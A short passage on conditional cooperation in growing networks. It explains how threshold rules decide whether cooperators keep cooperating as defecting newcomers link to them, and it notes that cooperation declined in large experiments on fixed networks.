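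If players in a growing population were conditional cooperators, payoffs would not affect that race. With the thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours keeps cooperating after j defecting newcomers link to it if k is at least 4j. A newcomer linked only to cooperators would start to cooperate at its next update. Well-linked players would again be the hardest to convert, this time because one defector is a small share of their neighbours. How far this applies to real groups depends on how consistently people reciprocate. In the large experiments on fixed networks, many people had stopped cooperating before the end.
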